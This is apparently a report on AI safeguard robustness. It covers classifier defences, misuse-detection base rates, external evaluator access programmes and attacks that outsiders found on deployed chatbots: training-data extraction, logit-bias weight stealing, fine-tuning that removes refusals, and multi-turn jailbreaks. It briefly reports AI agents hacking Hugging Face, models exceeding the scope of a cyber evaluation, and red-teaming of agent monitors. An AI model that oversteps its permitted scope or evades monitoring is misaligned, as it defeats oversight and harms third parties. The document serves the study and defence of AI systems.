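| Attack success | 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them, on synthetic jailbreaks | No equivalent figure; one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 red-teaming attempts |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points added | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human red-teaming | About 4,700 hours on the prototype and 3,700 in the demo | 1,736 hours |
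| Universal jailbreaks found | None on the prototype, one in the demo | None |

The figure of about 1 percent for extra compute comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues also report 3.5 percent, but that is relative to the compute used by the older classifiers, not the compute used to run the model.

The cost reduction is very large, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design. At that rate, they would expect to find 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time if attempts were independent and equally difficult. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version with two stages but no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

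The drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent also makes the new design look better than it probably is. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. Most of the difference seems to come from thresholds, training or measurement rather than the new architecture.

Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but don't report those groups' results separately. Anthropic has also offered outsiders up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its classifiers.

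### Rare requests and false alarms

Dangerous requests are presumably a tiny share of ordinary traffic, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector that catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

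On a test set in which half the requests are dangerous, 99.9 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real. A researcher who saw only the test set could conclude that banning anyone who triggered an alarm was safe. On the live service, that policy would ban about 100 innocent people for every guilty one.

Catching every dangerous request would add only one true alarm a day. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 9 percent. The developer therefore has more to gain from studying harmless traffic, especially requests that look dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so an average over all traffic can hide a serious problem for chemists.

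At 10 million requests a day, the 2026 system would send about 550,000 to its second stage and refuse about 5,000. If only 100 of the requests were dangerous, at least 98 percent of the refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a mistake leaves one question unanswered, but not when it leads to a ban.

Public datasets are an imperfect substitute for this traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations, but in production it refused 0.038 percent. In the example, that would be 3,800 refusals a day instead of 10,000. The error happened to be convenient, since it meant fewer refusals, but someone with only WildChat could not have known its direction.

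### Accounts and identities

A developer can also look for patterns across an account's requests. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), from the AI training-data and evaluation company Scale AI, argues that this can prevent much of the harm that refusals miss. Many harmful projects take a long series of requests, and if a few users make most of the dangerous requests, banning those users helps a lot even if some of their early attempts succeed.

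In the base-rate example, suppose the traffic comes from a million accounts making ten requests each, and ten of those accounts make all 100 dangerous requests. If false alarms are independent, about 45 innocent accounts will trigger two or more alarms in a day, and on average fewer than one will trigger three or more. The ten dangerous accounts will almost certainly trigger at least three each, so a rule that flags accounts with three or more alarms would find them with very few mistakes.

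In practice, however, false alarms are not independent. A toxicologist could trigger dozens in a week, and an attacker could spread requests over many accounts. After a conversation, investigators can look for other evidence, such as what the user did after a refusal or whether several accounts sent the same unusual text. They can use slower methods or human reviewers that would be impractical for every request.

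Some developers publish misuse reports describing accounts they have banned and what the users were doing. An outsider can discover that a jailbreak works, but usually not whether criminals use it or what they use it to ask for. With an account's history, a developer can sometimes reconstruct a whole operation, including failed attempts, changes of tactics and links to other accounts. Researchers can use these reports to correct their guesses about attackers. But the reports cover only the abuse that the developer detected and chose to publish, so they can't show how much the developer missed.

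Bans do little if the user can open another account. Identity checks make that harder and allow tiered access, in which verified users get capabilities that anonymous ones don't. For example, a developer could let a biologist at a known laboratory ask questions that it blocks for everyone else. This would reduce false alarms among the people most likely to trigger them, but attackers could steal or buy verified accounts, and legitimate researchers without an institution might have trouble qualifying. Wang and colleagues recommend more work on proving identity and detecting people who run many accounts, but don't measure how well either works.

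### Retraining after an incident

When someone finds a new attack, the developer first has to work out what failed. During the prototype bounty, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the output, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed the error.

If the classifier is at fault, the developer can often fix it without changing the main model, by adding a category to the constitution, generating examples of the new attack and retraining the classifier. The developer then needs to check that the fix stops variations on the attack without blocking too many ordinary users, ideally with a shadow run on current traffic. Anthropic says that on a real service it could also investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and use what it learned to update the classifiers.

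A backdoor in the model itself would be harder to fix. Deleting the poisoned documents doesn't remove what the model has learned from them. The developer could continue training on clean data, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In Hu and colleagues' most successful attack, the success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7 percent after the last. If further training failed, the developer might have to return to a version saved before the poisoning or retrain from scratch.

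### How much can outsiders study?

These problems are partly open to outsiders. An academic group could build a reasonable replica of the classifier from open models. The recipe is mostly public, although Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security. The harmless examples came from contractors, and an open model without refusal training could replace Anthropic's helpful-only model.

Outsiders can study probes on open models too. Cunningham and colleagues use one, Gemma 3 27B, to illustrate how much compute a probe needs. A probe reading all the model's layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. But outsiders can't use a replica to measure how often Anthropic's own probe raises false alarms.

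Synthetic traffic is useful for testing the logic of a monitoring system. Researchers can simulate a million accounts, hide a few attackers among them and compare rules for deciding whom to investigate. But they have to choose how common the attackers are and how the attackers behave, and those choices largely determine the results. It would help if researchers published detection and false-positive rates separately, so that a developer could combine them with its own base rate of attackers. Simulated attackers should also face query limits and bans, as real ones do. For this reason, Wang and colleagues criticize attacks that depend on unlimited queries.

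Shared conversation datasets provide more realistic harmless requests. They are probably much worse for studying serious misuse, since people planning a crime have good reason to avoid a service that publishes their chats. Developers could release some statistics without the conversations, such as how many alarms a typical account triggers. Anthropic has run a pilot giving three outside research groups access to aggregate usage data, but aggregate data can't show how one attacker's behavior changed over several weeks.

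Outsiders can study pretraining by testing attacks and filters on open datasets and models of increasing size, then extrapolating. The results may not hold at the frontier, but small experiments can still show which large ones are worth running. The poisoning study began this way. According to its contribution notes, Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, then ran the large pretraining experiments that tested it.

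## Programs that give outsiders privileged access

Besides running joint projects like the poisoning study, developers give selected outsiders more access than the public gets, under stated technical and legal conditions. Researchers call these more formal arrangements structured access. They range from some free queries to a desk in the company's office. Greater access often comes with tighter limits on what the outsider can publish.

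### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues concluded in 2024 that black-box testing is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but can't prove that a system is safe, which is usually the claim people want an audit to support.

The problem is probably worst for backdoors. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers, and a tester sending a million queries a second would need about 32 years to try them all. A tester with the weights can look for traces of the backdoor in the model's activations, and one with the training records can look for the poisoned documents. Neither search is sure to succeed, but both are more promising than guessing triggers.

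The argument doesn't show that auditors need the weights for every question, and more access does nothing to make an auditor independent.

The EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- Black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update to an existing model.
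- Grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater capabilities.
- White-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the result.

Casper is one of the paper's five authors, so the paper develops his earlier argument more than it independently confirms it. Its most useful idea is to treat model access, information and time separately. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so a team with full access to the weights for three days might learn less than a team with API access for two months.

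### From free queries to model internals

API credits pay for queries, which helps with finding rare failures, but researchers still use the same product as every other customer and face the same risk of a ban. A developer can remove that risk by exempting their accounts. However, researchers can't use an exempt account to test whether the monitoring that leads to bans works, so a study of the whole system would also need some ordinary accounts.

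Developers sell some kinds of deeper access to anyone. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Models without the usual safeguards are much harder to get. For its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and OpenAI updated its answers to a METR risk questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

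Anthropic's terms for a similar evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 were somewhat better for METR. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. METR did the work unpaid.

These evaluations mainly measured what the models could do. For robustness research, an unguarded model is most useful as a baseline. Without one, an outsider could easily credit a safeguard with stopping prompts that would never have worked, like most of those in Anthropic's red-teaming sample.

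A developer can also share details of its safeguards, from a basic list of defenses to thresholds, error rates and the design of its filters. At the most open level that Charnock and colleagues describe, evaluators can test the classifiers directly and see the data used for refusal training. A researcher who can see classifier scores can tell whether a failed attack nearly succeeded. This speeds up the research, but the time taken to break the system is then no longer a good estimate of how long an ordinary attacker would need.

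Some recent examples of this access involve monitors for a company's own AI agents rather than the classifiers that guard its public chatbot. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Access to activations and other internals is even rarer. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will have this access at OpenAI, on terms that look much like a contractor's.

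### Government testing agreements

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of whole products, joint red-teaming of safeguards against biological misuse, and quick exchanges with the company about fixes.

The most detailed example concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand the architecture. The team later attacked the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made these vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, and got past those protections about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems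 the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in.

It isn't clear how much of this depended on privileged access. The final attack worked on a released product, so a skilled outsider with an ordinary account might have found it eventually. Early access presumably saved time, and the team's mix of conventional security and AI expertise seems to have mattered at least as much. Direct contact with the developer also made it easier to get the flaws fixed.

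UK AISI's safeguard work is harder to assess from the developers' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues didn't report AISI's attacks on Anthropic's classifiers separately, and OpenAI says little about the biological safeguard tests beyond the fact that they took place.

One good way to report such tests is to give the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. If a strong team breaks every system it is given, pass-or-fail results are almost useless for measuring progress. But if the team needs one hour to break one version and 20 hours to break the next, the difference shows improvement. The comparison is fair only if the team has similar skills, tools and access each time. Even then, the figure measures only the time needed to find the first jailbreak. Once someone shares it, the next attacker may need only minutes.

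### Three weeks inside OpenAI

In 2026, outside evaluators began working inside OpenAI's offices. The first visit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days there investigating the agents' behavior. Mother Jones reports that they initially had only two days and were later invited back twice. They had too much material to analyze it all themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

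One employee from each nonprofit also took part in a longer pilot, from July 21 to August 11, to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes access to the company's codebase, internal documentation, and the monitors' prompts and configuration. Rein and Kaufman also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

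According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators on site, and the evaluators used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

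The evaluators also couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. By contrast, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covered the Hugging Face investigation, could state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* made a similar statement about all four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Readers can't check such a statement, but it's much better than not knowing whether a missing passage would change the conclusion.

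### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation on September 18. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to watch models in training and speak directly to staff. According to the announcement, there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

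Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it says governments or a shared fund should pay in the long term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and to have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, formed under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds and says it takes no money from AI companies.

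OpenAI first published a list of what it wanted assessors to examine and how they should work. One principle was that there should be time before publication to fix any problems found, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

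| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI provides | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records for that run | Findings, after redactions |
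| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's first assessment takes six weeks, and both sides intend to begin a second, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. METR has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a second, broader test of its monitoring systems, but they haven't settled the scope.

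#### How employee-like is it?

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom than an ordinary employee to ask staff what went wrong with a project. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

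In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. His firing gives him a reason to be critical, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, so he knows what such work requires.

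Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that Apollo's access to OpenAI isn't employee-like, but it is still much more than outside evaluators usually get. Some of the publication terms are also better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that too. Ordinary employees have no such rights, so "employee-like" is a poor standard for independence, even if it is useful for access.

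For robustness research, the subjects these programs cover matter as much as their terms. OpenAI's four assessments mainly examine whether models misbehave by themselves and whether the company would notice. METR's possible second assessment would test safeguards, but against OpenAI's own agents. None of the four primarily tests whether a malicious customer can jailbreak the product or whether a web page can hijack it. Accenture's work at Anthropic has a broader remit and may produce more evidence on those questions, if Anthropic lets Accenture publish it.

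### Why developers set limits

Reuters has reported that developers fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. This risk is larger when the same few organizations assess several developers, because staff can't forget what they learned at one developer when they assess the next. OpenAI's published protocols include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

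Security is a better reason for limiting some kinds of access. A list of attacks that defeat a live classifier would be useful to criminals, and a malicious evaluator could misuse an unguarded model directly. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key for public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but organizations with privileged access are clearly targets.

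The tests can also go wrong. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation. In response, OpenAI called for better monitoring, rules for stopping tests and faster notification of incidents.

The third constraint is staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions, supervise visitors and review the report, and the people who understand the safeguards best are probably also the ones improving them. A long evaluation can delay a release or produce results for a model that has since changed.

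Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of what visitors do, non-disclosure agreements and a dedicated liaison. Developers can also run white-box tools on their own servers, so that researchers can use gradients or activations without downloading the weights. The summer pilot supports part of this case, since two outsiders worked with OpenAI's code for three weeks under such controls. But solving one problem can make another worse, since escorting visitors to protect secrets takes up staff time.

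The three reasons also apply to different restrictions. Security can justify withholding a working attack until the developer fixes the flaw. It is a much weaker reason for withholding an overall success rate or for stopping an evaluator from saying that something is missing.

### Who gets in

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model before release. They received early checkpoints and the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. Adding Redwood, Transluce, Goodfire and Accenture gives nine organizations, none of which is a university.

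This list leaves out some programs, including smaller grants of API credits and occasional research collaborations. Some academics also get access through a second affiliation, as Xander Davies did through UK AISI for the poisoning study. But the deepest access seems to go overwhelmingly to government institutes, specialist nonprofits and contractors.

Some of the preference for professional evaluators over academics is justified. A developer would rather vet one organization with secure systems and full-time staff than 50 university groups. Evaluators often have to start at short notice and finish within a week, which is hard for someone who teaches. Confidentiality terms are also a bigger problem for a doctoral student, who needs publications, than for a paid consultant.

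Funding is likely to widen the gap. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend an average of at least $400 million a year on building capacity. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, an amount few academic robustness groups could match.

Concentrating access among a few evaluators has drawbacks for research as well as for academics. These evaluators can gain experience across several companies, but they may also come to use the same methods and miss the same attacks. Because developers choose the evaluators, even an unpaid one has some reason to avoid a public dispute if it hopes to be chosen again.

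Remote access to a fixed model version, with classifier scores and the option to turn off individual safeguards, would probably help far more academics than embedding more of them at labs, which is expensive. A developer would build the system once and could then add each new group at a lower cost. Researchers could also repeat their tests on the same model months later. Developers would still need to vet users and limit what they could extract, so the first version might reasonably exclude the most dangerous subjects.

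## Attacks on deployed chatbots found by outsiders, and what developers did

Most robustness researchers work outside frontier labs, with only an account and some money for queries. Since 2023, outsiders have used little more than that to extract training data from ChatGPT, recover part of a production model and remove a model's safety training. The consequences have ranged from an automated email to a model going offline worldwide.

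### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorize some of their training text, which can include private or licensed material. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this training text an attacker could extract by querying the models. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, so they were OpenAI's competitors as well as outsiders.

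The researchers started with nine open models whose training data is public, so they could check the output automatically. They counted an attack as successful when a model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of its training data verbatim. Earlier attacks worked much better than their inventors had realized, because the inventors had checked outputs by hand and missed most of the memorized text.

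GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, at first seemed to have memorized almost nothing. The team then found a type of prompt that made it drop its chatbot style and write general internet text, and it produced training data 150 times as often as normal. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team merged several public datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and searched it for matches. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 examples, and they estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as many. They couldn't count memorized text that wasn't in the collection, so the true yield was probably higher.

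The team found the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and allowed 90 days for a fix before publishing. It isn't clear exactly what OpenAI changed. Safety training had hidden the memorized text but left it in the model's weights, and blocking this type of prompt would have closed one route to the text without removing it.

The attack failed on every other production model the team tried. Later research suggests the broader problem has continued. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that an attacker who combines several extraction attacks can extract up to twice as much data, even when the developer has removed duplicates from the training data. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports pushing Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its chatbot style in a similar way, though GPT-5-mini resisted and the expected yield was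 too low to justify the expense of attempting actual extraction.

### Part of a model through its API

Several of the same researchers then targeted the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models through the ordinary API.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix **W** with *l* rows and *h* columns to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. The hidden dimension, *h*, is often a few thousand, while *l* can be around 100,000. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns, so however many lists an attacker collects, at most *h* of them can be linearly independent.

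On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, only the first 2,048 lists the team collected added information, which showed that *h* was 2,048. A standard matrix decomposition of the same lists also gives **W**, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

No commercial API that the team knew of returned full lists of scores. But OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely through a setting called logit bias. Together, these two features provided enough information to reconstruct the full lists.

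For under $20, the team extracted the whole matrix from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting the matrix from the cheaper of the two versions they tested would cost under $2,000. They chose not to extract it because they wanted to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed the sizes and asked them not to publish GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension.

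OpenAI gave permission for this attack before the team ran it on the company's models, and one author worked there. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before publication to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

Making the attack more expensive is a weak defense. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the attack costs ten times as much with only one of the features as with both. If a developer only banned the combination, the estimated cost would rise from $2,000 to about $20,000, which a competitor could easily pay. Other API settings might also leak the same information. Removing logit bias would stop the published attack, but customers have legitimate uses for that feature.

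The stolen layer is a small part of the model. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers, and no immediate practical harm from losing this one. The countermeasures may have had a larger effect on outside researchers, who use log-probabilities to study rare failures.

### Fine-tuning away the refusals

In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), by researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford, tested whether the model would still refuse harmful requests after being fine-tuned through this service.

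The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The table shows the rate before and after fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on different kinds of data.

| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
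| 10 examples with no harmful content, written to make the model obedient | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The first attack cost less than $0.20. The cases in the last two rows are arguably more worrying because they involve no attacker. A company could fine-tune a model on harmless data for its own customers and weaken its refusals without noticing.

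Qi and colleagues also tested the obvious defenses. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data flagged none of 100 openly harmful examples. The researchers' GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, so OpenAI could easily have improved its screening. But the judge missed the obedience examples, which contained nothing harmful to detect. Mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the rate before fine-tuning.

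Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. The team trained a backdoor into a model, which then gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of test requests without the trigger and 63.3 percent with it.

The team told OpenAI about the attack before publishing in October 2023, and said their discussions might lead to some mitigations. Developers have kept selling fine-tuning, including for more capable models such as GPT-4o. Better screening would stop the crudest version of the attack, but the results for harmless data suggest that fine-tuning itself causes the rest of the problem, which no filter on uploads can fully solve.

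### GPT-5's first day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after a new form of safety training and about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day.

NeuralTrust and Tenable used variations on known techniques that approach a forbidden subject gradually over several messages. NeuralTrust got instructions for a simple incendiary weapon in three messages, and Tenable did so in four. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the model's safety at 13.6 percent with no safety-related system prompt and 57.1 percent with a basic one.

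These results are easy to overstate. Crude incendiaries are far less dangerous than the chemical and biological weapons that developers guard against most heavily, and none of the three groups was reported to have a universal jailbreak. SPLX's scores also changed so much with the system prompt that they are weak evidence about GPT-5 in any particular product. Still, known techniques worked quickly despite thousands of hours of testing.

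An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that the company was continually improving its safeguards but did not name a specific fix. SC Media doesn't mention any private warning to OpenAI before the groups went public. In 2026, UK AISI went beyond these hand-written attacks with an automated black-box attack that worked against deployed classifiers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of a model with strong hacking abilities. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for cyber defense. Both were offline three days after Fable 5's release.

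On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

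Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the technique took three words, and Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

The dispute is about whether this was dangerous. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the flaws were minor, already known and could be found by other public models. It later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement hadn't mentioned. According to Anthropic, every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

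Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, is the main outside supporter of Anthropic's view. She read the Amazon report and thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She is a respected specialist, but according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had given her the report. She also joined an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Other experts quoted by CyberScoop also said that nobody had shown a bypass that gave access to the dangerous new capabilities.

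Several important points are still uncertain:

- The government's reasoning. The order gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. CyberScoop reports that a second researcher's jailbreak claim also alarmed officials.
- Amazon's role. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). Amazon would not confirm this, nor that it had tested the model for jailbreaks, as the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports. It is also unclear when Anthropic first saw the findings.
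- Whether Anthropic refused to act. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had explained why the technique didn't reveal a flaw in its safety systems. Both accounts could be true, since an official could easily take that explanation as a refusal.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and announced it 18 days after the order. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted a tradeoff like this, telling the Washington Examiner that no one could stop the technique without making models worse at finding bugs and testing patches.

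She was probably right about the class of flaw. People who want to fix a program and people who want to attack it both need to know where it is weak. A classifier can block one way of asking about those weaknesses, or it can block nearly all such requests and lose the defenders as customers.

### Kinds of response

The weakest response is none. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. His email included screenshots of answers about building a chemical weapon, with the details redacted. This is his own account, and xAI could have made a change without telling him.

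Blocking a specific string is quick and easy, but it doesn't last. When developers blocked the suffixes published in 2023, new ones from the same search still worked. Retraining a classifier or model can cover variations that nobody has tried yet, but it also leads to more refusals for ordinary users. Removing or restricting a feature works best when an attack depends on that feature and most customers can do without it. Withdrawing the model stops every attack on it but also ends all legitimate use. The government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5, so that case offers little evidence about when a developer would choose to withdraw a model.

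| Case | Access used | Developer told | Response | Time taken | What the response closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data | Queries | August 30, 2023 | Unclear | 90 days allowed | At most one route to the memorized text |
| Last layer of OpenAI models | API with log-probabilities and logit bias | Before the extraction | Restricted features | Done before publication | Made the attack harder or dearer; other routes possible |
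| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Public fine-tuning service | Before publication in October 2023 | Talks about mitigations | Unknown | Unclear; harmless data can also weaken refusals |
| GPT-5 jailbreaks | Queries | No private warning reported | General statement | No specific fix named | Nothing that outsiders can verify |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model | Apparently queries | October 2025 | Automated reply | None known | Nothing known |
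| Claude Fable 5 | Queries | Unclear; order came June 12, 2026 | Forced withdrawal, then a retrained classifier | 18 days | One technique, in over 99% of cases |

There is no good evidence that the developer fixed the whole class of flaw in any of these cases. OpenAI and Google probably came closest with their API changes, because the attack needed particular settings that they could restrict. Developers can't block jailbreaks the same way, because jailbreaks depend on the model's willingness to answer questions, which a chatbot needs.

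### Would the developers have found these flaws anyway?

Developers had better tools than outsiders for finding most of these flaws, but they still had to think of looking. OpenAI could have searched its own training data for matches, while outsiders had to assemble nine terabytes of substitute data. It also already knew its models' hidden dimensions.

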